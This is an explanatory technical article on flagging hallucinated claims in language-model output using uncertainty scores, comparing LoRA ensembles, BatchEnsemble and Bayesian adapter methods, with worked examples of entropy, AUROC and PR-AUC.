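# Detecting faithfulness and factual hallucinations with adapter ensembles and uncertainty heads

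## Faithfulness errors, factual errors and the idea of flagging them by uncertainty

A large language model generates text by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. This procedure does not check the text against a document or the world, and models regularly produce fluent text that is wrong, which is usually called hallucination. A person can catch hallucinations by looking up every statement, which is slow, and software can compare the output with a reference text if one is available. A third approach uses the model's own uncertainty and needs neither manual checking nor a reference text. Some methods of this type measure uncertainty by comparing the predictions of an ensemble, a set of slightly different versions of one model. Others train an uncertainty head, a small network that uses the model's internal signals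 to score its claims.

### Unsupported and untrue

A faithfulness hallucination is an output that the supplied text or instructions do not support, even if it is true. A factual hallucination is an output that is false, whether or not any text was supplied. These terms follow *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023). Arteaga, Schön and Pielawski (2024) adopted them in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs* for their experiments with adapter-based ensembles, and recent work such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses them.

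An answer can contain a faithfulness error, a factual error, or both. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Workers completed the Eiffel Tower in 1899" and asks when workers completed the tower. The correct year is 1889, so a model that answers "1899" makes only a factual error, while one that answers "1889" from memory makes only a faithfulness error. A model that answers "1925" makes both. If the passage gave the correct year, any answer other than "1889" would be both unfaithful and false.

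How often unsupported claims are also false depends heavily on the task. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied systems that fetch documents and put them into the prompt. They split long answers by a small Llama model into single claims and labelled each claim for both faithfulness and factuality. The retrieved passages failed to support 62.6% of the claims, but only 5.8% were false, so more than nine in ten of the unsupported claims were not false. The prompt had asked for an equal mix of details from the passages and from the model's own knowledge, so an ordinary system would probably show a smaller gap. By contrast, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, found that when older systems summarised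 news articles, over 90% of the material they added was erroneous.

In that older literature, "factual hallucination" means nearly the opposite of what it means today. Maynez and colleagues used it for content that is true but unsupported by the source. For example, one summary correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, a year the article never mentioned. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) used the phrase in the same way. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) counts several overlapping classification schemes in use and concludes that the field has still not settled on one.

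Faithfulness errors take at least two forms that matter for detection. In the first, the passage does not contain the answer and the model answers anyway. If the model is told to use only the Eiffel Tower sentence and is asked which city the tower stands in, the faithful response is "I don't know"; "Paris" is true but still a faithfulness hallucination. In the second, the passage contains the answer and the model misreads it. Given "Workers began the tower in 1887 and completed it in 1889", it might name 1887 as the year of completion. *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy and detector of hallucinations, treats contradiction of the input as a separate class and attributes it to failed recall or misunderstanding of the text.

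Arteaga and colleagues tested faithfulness only on questions that the passage doesn't answer. They used SQuAD 2.0, a collection of passages and questions in which some questions have no answer in the passage. They told the model to reply "I don't know" to those questions and counted any other reply as a faithfulness hallucination. Their evaluation set held 5,000 unanswerable questions and no answerable ones, so it couldn't show whether their method detects errors where the passage contains the answer but the model misreads it. This limits how far their result applies to such errors. If the passage has no answer, the model may spread probability over many possible first words, but if it picks the wrong one of two dates in the passage, it can give that date as much probability as it would have given the right one.

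### From probabilities to a flag

At each step the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability. Entropy condenses that distribution into one number:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log_2 p(v)$$

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens $v$ and the base-2 logarithm gives the result in bits. Take a case with only two live options. At 50% each, the entropy is exactly 1 bit. At 90% and 10% it is 0.47 bits, and at 99% and 1% it is 0.08. Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits. To call a model "certain" in this sense is only to describe how tightly the probability bunches on a few tokens.

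Arteaga and colleagues print one example of each case, with entropies computed from an ensemble's averaged distribution. When the passage contained the answer, "pattern recognition receptors", the first token had an entropy of 0.18 bits, about what a 97-to-3 split between two tokens would give. When the passage contained no answer and the model produced the name of a park instead of "I don't know", the first token had 2.02 bits. The second token of the park's name had 0.03 bits, the third had 0.56, and the remaining four had zero. Once the model has produced the start of a name, the rest follows almost automatically. How a method combines token scores into a score for the answer therefore matters a lot. The maximum over the name's seven tokens is 2.02 bits, while the average is only 0.37. These two hand-picked answers illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how reliable it is.

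The simplest way to turn a score into a flag is to set a threshold. A threshold of 1 bit on the first token flags the park but not the receptors. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, use confidence instead. Each answer gets a score between 0 and 1, and the detector flags it if the score is below a chosen value $\tau$. Raising $\tau$ catches more errors but also flags more correct answers.

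A trained classifier replaces the hand-set cut-off with one learned from examples. Arteaga and colleagues collected 5,000 outputs for each task, labelled each as hallucinated or not, and fed the uncertainty estimates to five standard classifiers, including logistic regression and a random forest. They trained the classifiers on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. A classifier can use several uncertainty estimates at once, but it needs labelled errors to learn from, and the result may depend on which errors those were. Bouchard and Chauhan tune a weighted average of scores on graded answers for a similar purpose. They call it an ensemble, but it combines scores and does not require more than one model.

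### Where the score comes from

The uncertainty estimate that needs the least computation uses a single model's token probabilities for the answer it has just given. Adding up their logarithms gives the log-probability of the whole answer. This sum falls as answers get longer (ten tokens at 90% each have a joint probability of only 35%), so many methods average over tokens instead. Fadeeva and colleagues found that the computation added less than 0.1 seconds to a generation that took 2.2 seconds. It requires access to the probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. A more basic weakness is that token probabilities reflect wording as well as content. A model may split its probability between "1889" and "In 1889", for example, even though the year is the same.

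Repeated sampling avoids this problem by asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and comparing the answers. Semantic entropy is the best-known measure of this kind. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, groups the answers that imply each other, and the method then computes entropy over the groups. In the discrete version that Bouchard and Chauhan use, a group's probability is its share of the samples. Suppose four samples read "1889", "In 1889", "Workers finished it in 1889" and "1887". All four strings differ, so the entropy over strings is 2 bits, but the meanings split three to one, which gives 0.81 bits. The method requires several generations for each question plus the comparisons, and the score depends on the sampling settings. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for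 Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that a low temperature (a setting that favours the likeliest tokens) makes samples agree whether or not the model has reliable knowledge.

The remaining source of uncertainty estimates is an ensemble of models. Copies of the same network trained from different random starting points or on different data should agree where the training data determined the answer and disagree where it did not. In practice, one averages the members' next-token distributions and takes the entropy of the average. High entropy can mean that every member is uncertain or that the members confidently predict different tokens. The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is meant to separate these cases. Kang and colleagues consider ensembles a principled way to measure missing knowledge but largely impractical, because training even one large model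 is so expensive.

Adapters reduce the resources an ensemble needs. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is a small trainable update added to a weight matrix, formed as the product of two thin matrices. The original weights stay frozen during fine-tuning. Because an adapter is much smaller than the model it modifies, an ensemble can use several adapters on one shared model instead of several separately trained models.

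### Measuring a detector

Accuracy, the share of outputs that a detector classifies correctly, is not very informative on its own. The main ensemble of Arteaga and colleagues detected factual errors on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, with 68.0% accuracy. The underlying model answered 56.7% of the questions correctly. A detector that never flagged anything would have been right about 57% of the time, so the uncertainty scores added about 11 percentage points. On the long answers that Fadeeva and colleagues labelled, the same detector would reach about 94% accuracy, because only about 6% of the verifiable claims were false.

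AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold and doesn't depend on the share of errors. It is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct answer. If two errors score 0.9 and 0.4 and three correct answers score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the error has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. Kang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.80 for semantic entropy on short trivia answers by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and 0.68 on claims in biographies the same model wrote.

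A detector with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful when errors are rare. For example, a detector might catch 80% of errors and wrongly flag 20% of correct claims. If 500 of 1,000 claims are false, it raises 500 flags, and 400 of them are right. If only 60 are false, it raises 236 flags, and 48 of them are right. The detector separates errors from correct claims equally well in both cases, but in the second a reader would check about four false alarms for each real error.

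PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, reflects this. Precision is the share of flags that are right, recall is the share of errors that get a flag, and the curve plots one against the other as the threshold changes. Random guessing yields a PR-AUC equal to the share of errors, so interpreting a score requires knowing that share. Fadeeva and colleagues built a detector, FRANQ, that estimates whether the passages support a claim and weights two different uncertainty scores accordingly. Its main version had an average PR-AUC of 0.63 on short answers and 0.14 on long ones. Part of this drop arises because roughly 30% of the short answers were false, against 6% of the claims in long ones, and 0.14 is still more than double what guessing achieves there. AUROC also fell, from 0.80 to 0.64, so some of the decline reflects weaker detection. The guessing level also depends on which class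 the PR-AUC is computed for. Fadeeva and colleagues compute it for finding false claims, whereas the survey by Kang and colleagues describes it for finding correct ones.

Noise in the labels also affects all three metrics. Two human annotators checked 100 of the Llama claims and agreed on truth for 87% of them and on faithfulness for 78%.

The choice of label can even reverse the relationship between a score and the error it is meant to detect. Fadeeva and colleagues removed the retrieved passages from the prompt and computed the probability the model assigned to each claim. Low probability predicted falsehood moderately well among the unsupported claims, with an AUROC of 0.67, but it predicted lack of support far worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.27. A claim that is assigned a high probability without the passages probably came from the model's memory. Studies of hallucination detectors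 therefore need to state which kind of error they target before their results can be compared.

### The confident error

Everything above assumes that a model is less certain when it is wrong, and there is a fair case for this. Kang and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to produce a plausible guess when they lack the knowledge to answer. When a model guesses, other answers are nearly as probable as the one it gives. The AUROC values of 0.7 to 0.8 on short questions show that models do tend to be less certain when they are wrong, but with many exceptions.

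The exceptions are confident errors. Kang and colleagues give the example of how many goals Lionel Messi has scored this year. The right answer changes from week to week, but a model without access to new information keeps the answer it learned and the uncertainty that went with it. The faulty Eiffel Tower passage could also produce a confident error. Fadeeva and colleagues note that models become more confident in statements that appear in retrieved text, whether or not they are correct. The answer "1899" may well have very low entropy as a result, which is correct for a detector of faithfulness errors but a miss for a detector of factual errors. To study such misses, Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite half of the retrieved passages with plausible wrong dates, names and places. For answers that the passages supported, the most effective score was again the probability with the passages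 removed, which can help only if the model's own memory is more accurate than the passage.

Sampling more answers or adding more ensemble members does not by itself catch confident errors. A model that has firmly learned a wrong fact will repeat it in every sample, and adapters built on the same frozen model may share the mistake. The error then gets the same uncertainty score as a correct answer, so a threshold strict enough to catch it also flags correct answers.

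## Building an ensemble from low-rank adapters

A deep ensemble, the standard form of model ensemble, averages the probabilities of $M$ copies of a network trained from different random starting points:

$$p_{\text{ens}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x; W_m)$$

where $W_m$ stands for the weights of member $m$. For a large language model this takes a lot of memory. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the example of LLaMA-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters. One copy takes up 25 GB on disk and needs about 6 seconds to load onto a GPU, so five copies would take up 125 GB. Fine-tuning full copies also has a second drawback. They all start from the same pretrained weights, so the ensemble loses the random starting points that normally make its members differ.

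Researchers have found three cheaper constructions. Each keeps a single copy of the pretrained weights and varies only a small addition to them.

### A separate adapter for each member

In a LoRA ensemble, every member uses the same frozen weight matrix $W_0$ but has its own low-rank adapter:

$$W_m = W_0 + B_m A_m$$

For a $d \times k$ matrix $W_0$, $B_m$ is $d \times r$ and $A_m$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is small, often 8. Implementations also multiply the product $B_m A_m$ by a fixed constant. $A_m$ starts with random values and $B_m$ starts at zero, so their product is zero and every member is initially identical to the pretrained model. Training then adjusts $A_m$ and $B_m$ separately for each member.

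The members start out making the same predictions but diverge during training. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix. The gradient for $B_m$ is proportional to $G A_m^{\top}$. At the first step, $G$ is the same for all members that see the same examples, but $A_m$ differs, so each $B_m$ moves in a different direction. Showing members the examples in different orders also makes $G$ differ. Wang and colleagues tested these two sources of diversity separately on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. Either one alone made the ensemble better than a single adapter, and data order contributed more. They recommend using both.

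The main experiments used five adapters on the query and value matrices of LLaMA-13B, which are part of the attention layers that combine information from different tokens. Across six multiple-choice datasets, the ensemble usually had higher accuracy than its average member and better calibration, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often it was right. Adding members improved results up to 20, with diminishing gains. An ensemble that retrained only the model's last layer, which takes less compute, did much worse, with 52% accuracy on CommonsenseQA against 83% for the LoRA ensemble.

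Fine-tuned adapters tend to become overconfident, and averaging five of them did not fully solve this. Wang and colleagues therefore added very strong weight decay, which shrinks weights towards zero at every training step, but only to $B$:

$$B \leftarrow B - \gamma\,(g + \lambda B)$$

Here $g$ is the normalised gradient, $\gamma$ is the step size and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. A common default for $\lambda$ is 0.01, while Wang and colleagues used values from 100 to 1,000. With their step size of 0.00005, a $\lambda$ of 1,000 removes 5% of $B$ at every step, while the default removes 0.00005%. Shrinking $B$ shrinks the whole update $BA$, which pulls the member back towards the pretrained model. Decay on $A$ alone did not fix the overconfidence, and decay on both matrices reduced accuracy sharply. Decay on $B$ alone usually improved calibration but lowered accuracy somewhat.

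With a squared penalty on $B$ alone, doubling $B$ and halving $A$ quadruples the penalty, even though the product $BA$ and therefore the model are unchanged. Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, avoid this by penalising the squared size of $BA$. They derive the penalty from a Bayesian prior, which assumes before fine-tuning that good weights follow a normal distribution centred on the pretrained ones. A stronger penalty corresponds to a narrower distribution. The ensemble members then represent separate peaks in an approximation of the posterior, the distribution of plausible weights after training.

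Balabanov and Linander trained five rank-8 adapters on Mistral-7B, again on query and value matrices. Each adapter has 3.4 million trainable parameters, about 0.05% of the model. On CommonsenseQA, the ensemble overfitted much less than its individual members. On two subsets of MMLU, it performed about the same as a single member, which they attribute to the small amount of training data.

### How different can the adapters be?

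All members of a LoRA ensemble share the same pretraining, which probably limits how much they can disagree. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) studied this with small character-level models in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. Some of these models shared part of their training and then continued separately on differently ordered data. The later they branched off, the less they disagreed, and the decline followed a power law. Adapters branch off only after pretraining, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that LoRA ensembles are significantly less diverse than ensembles whose members were trained entirely separately.

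Studies that use LoRA ensembles differ in how much they vary the members. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) uses five rank-8 adapters with identical settings and different random seeds. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) also uses five adapters, but varies their ranks (from 4 to 16), their learning rates (by up to a factor of five), and the sets of weight matrices they modify. Each adapter also trains on its own bootstrap sample, drawn at random with replacement from the training data. Disagreement among these adapters therefore also reflects fine-tuning choices that the data don't settle.

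Some evidence suggests that such measures work. *POETS* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train an ensemble of adapters on a model's last layer, found that raising the rank from 16 to 256 consistently increased the differences between the members' predictions. Randomly reweighting the training examples for each member, a form of bootstrapping, also helped. These results may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning with adapters throughout the model.

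Another option is to train the adapters together so that they specialise. Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026), in *Soft Specialists*, give each adapter a share of every training example, according to how well it already predicts the answer:

$$w_m = \frac{p_m(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_j p_j(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

Suppose one adapter gives the target answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.01. With $\alpha = 1$, the first adapter gets 99% of the example's weight in training. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it gets 90%, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero the split becomes even, as in ordinary training. This weighting is meant to let different adapters represent conflicting parts of the training data, which a single adapter would have to average over. Their disagreement therefore has a slightly different meaning from disagreement among adapters that learned the same task independently.

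### One matrix that each member rescales

BatchEnsemble needs even fewer parameters per member. All members share one weight matrix $U$, and member $i$ adds only two vectors, $r_i$ and $s_i$:

$$W_i = U \circ (r_i s_i^{\top})$$

The symbol $\circ$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the weight in row $j$ and column $k$ becomes $U_{jk}$ times the $j$-th entry of $r_i$ times the $k$-th entry of $s_i$. For an input $x$, this gives

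$$W_i x = r_i \circ \big(U (s_i \circ x)\big)$$

In other words, the member scales each input, applies the shared matrix and then scales each output. Take this small example:

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad r = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 \\ 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \quad s = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1.2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W = \begin{pmatrix} 2.2 & 1.32 \\ 0 & 3.24 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the input $(1, 1)$, scaling by $s$ gives $(1, 1.2)$, multiplying by $U$ gives $(3.2, 3.6)$, and scaling by $r$ gives $(3.52, 3.24)$. Multiplying the input by $W$ directly gives the same result. The zero in $U$ is still zero in $W$ because scaling can strengthen or weaken an existing connection but can't create one. Scaling also can't change one weight without affecting others in the same row or column. A LoRA member can create connections because its update is added to the weights, although the update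 must have low rank.

Earlier work had used BatchEnsemble to pretrain language models. In 2023, Wang and colleagues thought it would be difficult to adapt to fine-tuning because the new factors might overpower the pretrained weights. Arteaga and colleagues solved this by starting the factors near 1, which leaves the pretrained weights almost unchanged. A LoRA update can start at zero because it is added to the weight, but BatchEnsemble's factors multiply the weight. If both factors started at 0.02, the weight would shrink to 0.04% of its original value.

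Standard initialisation schemes draw random numbers around zero, which made the model's answers nonsense. Arteaga and colleagues kept the variance of such a scheme but moved the mean to 1. They compared two schemes and chose He initialisation, which has the larger variance, because its answers were more varied but still coherent. They illustrate that choice with only one question. The evidence that the random factors do no harm is better. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the ensemble had an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer) of 37.9 before any fine-tuning, against 37.2 for the original model.

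Rescaling alone gives the model little room to learn a new task, so Arteaga and colleagues also train one LoRA adapter that all members share:

$$W_i = (U_0 + BA) \circ (r_i s_i^{\top})$$

where $U_0$ is the pretrained matrix. After training they add $BA$ to $U_0$ permanently, which leaves one full matrix and two vectors per member. A LoRA ensemble can't do the same without creating a full matrix for every member, because each has a different $BA$. Arteaga and colleagues put adapters on all of the model's modules, not just the attention layers, in the belief that this would make the ensemble more diverse. The shared adapter changes $U_0$ in the same way for every member, though, so any differences between members have to come from the vectors.

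Arteaga and colleagues also tried to increase diversity by injecting noise during training. The method, anchored ensembling, pulls each member towards its own randomly chosen values, so that the members don't all converge to the same ones. It can become unstable in larger models, so they added a normalisation term.

### A distribution over one adapter

One can also train a single adapter and replace its fixed weights with a probability distribution. Each draw gives a slightly different model, and averaging predictions over several draws takes the place of averaging over ensemble members.

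Laplace-LoRA does this after ordinary fine-tuning. It fits a normal distribution around the trained adapter weights and sets its width from the curvature of the loss. The distribution is narrow for a weight if the loss rises steeply as that weight moves, and wide if the loss is flat, because many values then fit the data about equally well. Doyle, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* that the method has to estimate this curvature and relies on a linear approximation of the model for predictions.

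BLoB, short for Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation, learns the distribution during fine-tuning. It keeps $B$ fixed for each prediction but learns a mean and a variance for every entry of $A$, which increases the number of trainable parameters by about half.

Later methods reduce this overhead by attaching uncertainty to whole components of the adapter. The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ simpler matrices, each the product of a column of $B$ and the matching row of $A$. BayesLoRA, proposed by Doyle and colleagues, learns one noise level per component and removes very noisy components from the model. In ordinary LoRA, the components have no fixed meaning, because replacing $B$ with $BR$ and $A$ with $R^{-1}A$, for any invertible matrix $R$, mixes them without changing the product. Doyle and colleagues prove that separate noise levels remove most of this freedom, so it makes sense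 to call one component more uncertain than another.

A 2026 method called DALorRA uses switches instead of noise. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, write the update as

$$\Delta W = \sum_{j=1}^{r} z_j\, b_j a_j$$

where $b_j$ is a column of $B$, $a_j$ is a row of $A$, and $z_j$ is either 1 or 0. The probability that $z_j$ equals 1 is a trainable parameter. Training minimises the average loss over random settings of the switches, plus a penalty for moving the probabilities away from a common starting value. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so training replaces it with a smooth approximation. To make a prediction, the method draws ten settings at random and averages the results. With rank 8, each matrix has 256 possible settings.

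Learning the probabilities appears to improve results. When Zhang and colleagues instead switched off a fixed number of randomly chosen components during training, the results were worse, and the best number to switch off varied by task.

All of these distributions describe variation around one trained solution. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues expect low diversity from them for the same reason as from LoRA ensembles. A LoRA ensemble, however, contains several separately trained adapters, which may have reached different solutions.

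### Memory and speed

The table shows the savings for a single weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which has 16,777,216 parameters. The adapters have rank 8, and each ensemble has four members.

| Construction | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Four full copies | 4 × 4,096 × 4,096 | 67,108,864 |
| LoRA ensemble, adapters only | 4 × 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) | 262,144 |
| BatchEnsemble, vectors only | 4 × (4,096 + 4,096) | 32,768 |
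| BLoB, one adapter and the variances for $A$ | 65,536 + 8 × 4,096 | 98,304 |
| DALorRA, one adapter and eight probabilities | 65,536 + 8 | 65,544 |

Every row except the first also requires the shared matrix. The four adapters add 1.6% to its size, and the BatchEnsemble vectors add 0.2%. During training, BatchEnsemble also needs the shared adapter, which adds 65,536 parameters until it is merged into the matrix. For all of LLaMA-13B, Wang and colleagues report that one adapter takes 30 MB, so five adapters and the base model need about 25.2 GB, compared with 125 GB for five full models.

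Sharing weights saves memory, but each member still has to process the input. A LoRA ensemble can keep the base model loaded and run it once per adapter, taking about 0.1 seconds for each swap. BatchEnsemble can process all members in one pass. It scales a copy of the input differently for each member, then multiplies all the copies by the shared matrix as one batch. The arithmetic still grows with the number of members, but generating text one token at a time is often limited by how fast the GPU can read the weights from memory, and the GPU needs to read them only once per batch. In principle, a LoRA ensemble could also share the multiplication by $W_0$ in this way.

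Arteaga and colleagues compared the average time per token of BatchEnsemble and repeated sampling from one model on a single A40 GPU. BatchEnsemble's speed advantage grew with the number of ensemble members. The comparison did not include the LoRA ensemble. A GPU can generate several samples in parallel, so the size of the advantage may depend on how the sampling baseline was implemented.

Methods that draw from a distribution are slow at prediction time for the same reason, even when they add almost no parameters. Zhang and colleagues timed several of them on an A40 with Llama-3.1-8B. DALorRA adds only 520 parameters to the 4.5 million in the adapters, and on a small version of WinoGrande, a commonsense reasoning dataset, it trained in 894 seconds, compared with 1,237 for ordinary LoRA. But its evaluation took 810 seconds with ten draws, compared with 104 for ordinary LoRA and 1,058 for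 BLoB. Replacing the random switches with their average values brings DALorRA's evaluation time close to that of ordinary LoRA, but it then makes only one prediction per input, so there is no disagreement to measure.

### The cost of diversity

An ensemble needs members that disagree, but making them disagree can also make them worse. The relationship is simple if one measures errors by the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. As Ravanbakhsh and colleagues set out,

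$$\text{loss of the ensemble} = \text{average loss of the members} - \text{spread}$$

where the spread is the improvement that comes from combining different predictions. Suppose two members give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Their average loss is 0.94 bits. The averaged probability is 0.6, which has a loss of 0.74 bits, so the spread is 0.21 bits after rounding. But two identical members that both gave the correct answer a probability of 0.7 would have a loss of only 0.51 bits, with no spread at all. More diversity improves predictions only if it increases the spread by more than it increases the members' average loss.

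Arteaga and colleagues' task scores suggest that this downside can be large. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B with each method, using four members per ensemble, and tested the resulting models on 5,000 questions from each dataset. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer.

| Method | MMLU accuracy | SQuAD F1 | SQuAD exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 56.3% | 92.1 | 85.1 |
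| LoRA ensemble | 44.6% | 84.4 | 68.4 |
| BatchEnsemble | 56.7% | 93.4 | 85.9 |
| BatchEnsemble with injected noise | 53.2% | 92.6 | 85.4 |

BatchEnsemble did about as well as the single model on MMLU. The gap of 0.4 percentage points is 20 questions out of 5,000, which could easily be chance. Injected noise lowered MMLU accuracy by 3.5 points but had little effect on SQuAD. The LoRA ensemble was almost 12 points less accurate than the single model on MMLU, even though its uncertainty scores were the most useful for detecting factual errors.

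Arteaga and colleagues attribute the LoRA ensemble's poor task scores to the strong weight decay on $B$. Wang and colleagues had developed this decay for adapters on the query and value matrices (Arteaga and colleagues say query and key), but Arteaga and colleagues applied it to adapters on every module. Their explanation is plausible, since strong decay keeps the adapters close to zero and can stop them from learning the task. They also suggest that the decay improved the uncertainty estimates by making the members more random. This is less obvious, because decay pulls every member towards the same pretrained model. Wang and colleagues did find that strong weight decay preserved the benefits of ensembling better than other forms of regularisation, but they could only guess why.

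Other experiments indicate that a LoRA ensemble need not lose accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested one on Llama-3.1-8B and found it more accurate than a single adapter on five of six tasks, by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points, and 0.5 points less accurate on the sixth. Doyle and colleagues report less consistent results for Llama 2 7B. Their ensemble gained about 0.6 points on two tasks, but its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 69.1% to 66.2%. Scores on that task varied by two to three points between training runs, so the drop may be noise. The 12-point loss in the experiment by Arteaga and colleagues therefore probably comes from their regularisation, and a LoRA ensemble with weaker decay might have matched BatchEnsemble on the same questions.

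## What disagreement among adapters measures and what it adds

Only disagreement distinguishes an ensemble whose members are all unsure from one whose members are confident in different answers, and it can't be measured from a single model's token probabilities. The case for training several adapters therefore depends largely on whether disagreement helps predict errors.

### Splitting the entropy

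Let $p_m(y)$ be the probability that member $m$ gives to token $y$, and let $\bar p(y)$ be the average over all $M$ members. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one member's distribution is from the average:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p) = \sum_y p_m(y)\,\log_2 \frac{p_m(y)}{\bar p(y)}$$

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Now average it over the members and write the logarithm of the ratio as a difference:

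$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_y p_m(y)\log_2 p_m(y) \;-\; \sum_y \bar p(y)\log_2 \bar p(y)$$

The double sum is the members' average entropy with a minus sign. The remaining term, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the average. Rearranging gives

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

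The epistemic part is zero only if all members predict the same distribution. It is also called mutual information, because it equals the average drop in uncertainty about the token from learning which member made the prediction. With $M$ members, it can't exceed $\log_2 M$ bits, or 2 bits when $M = 4$.

Consider a question with two options, A and B, where B is correct, and three possible ensembles of four members:

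| Ensemble | Members' probabilities for A/B | Predictive entropy | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | all four at 50/50 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 | 0 |
| Divided | two at 99/1, two at 1/99 | 1.00 bit | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Unanimously wrong | all four at 99/1 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 | 0 |

The undecided and divided ensembles have the same average, so a score based only on the average cannot distinguish them. This may not matter for flagging a likely error, since both answers deserve a flag, but it matters more for deciding what to do about the error. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) explains that more training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

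When every member of an ensemble confidently gives the same wrong answer, no way of combining their predictions can detect the error, because their probabilities would be exactly the same if that answer were correct.

Disagreement can also be low when no ensemble member can give the right answer. Balabanov and Linander use the prompt "The square root of 123456789 equals" as an example. It has a definite answer, but they expect a language model to spread its probability over many wrong ones, and they suggest that the architecture may prevent further training from fixing this. If every member spreads its probability in the same way, the formula classifies the uncertainty as aleatoric, just as it does for "The color of the sky is", which has several acceptable answers.

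When Balabanov and Linander gave their CommonsenseQA ensemble the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, many of the wrong answers had high predictive entropy but low mutual information, like those of the undecided ensemble. A detector that used only disagreement would miss these errors, while predictive entropy could catch them. When training continued past the best point, entropy on MMLU's social science questions fell and the ensemble gave more confident wrong answers. They show these patterns in histograms but do not report how well either score detects errors.

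### Disagreement without ignorance, and ignorance without disagreement

Adapters can disagree about wording when they agree about the answer. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, give an example from CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions about short passages. The passage says that families prepare special holiday meals for Diwali, and the question asks what they make for the event. Five adapters on Llama-3.1-8B gave these probabilities to the first token of the answer:

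| First token | Adapter 1 | Adapter 2 | Adapter 3 | Adapter 4 | Adapter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "special" | 0.684 | 0.029 | 0.245 | 0.925 | 0.938 |
| "Special" | 0.222 | 0.847 | 0.666 | 0.046 | 0.013 |

With all other tokens grouped together, the mutual information is 0.49 bits. It drops to 0.01 bits if "special" and "Special" count as the same token, so nearly all of the disagreement was about capitalization.

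Adapters can also disagree too little because they share their pretraining. Work on images indicates that the training recipe can partly make up for this. In *ST-LoRA* (2026), a study of agricultural image segmentation, low-rank members disagreed less than fully trained ones under the plainest training recipe. Randomly altering the training images increased disagreement in both groups, and mutual information then became higher among the low-rank members. In *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024), starting the adapters from more widely spread random values made them less alike and improved accuracy and calibration, until too wide a spread made training unstable.

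However, more accurate estimates of disagreement do not necessarily detect more errors. In *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used small language models to estimate the epistemic uncertainty of a larger one. They compared these estimates with the disagreement among copies of the large model with random noise added to the weights. Small models trained on separate parts of the data had an average estimation error of 0.204, compared with 0.317 for models that differed only in their random initialisation. Park and colleagues conclude that random initialisation alone makes the small models converge towards the same predictions. But combining separate data with different initialisations gave an error of 0.314, which their explanation doesn't account for.

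The improvement disappeared when the estimates were used to find wrong solutions to grade-school maths problems. The small models trained on separate data reached an AUROC of 0.784, while those without this training reached 0.785 despite an estimation error of 0.327.

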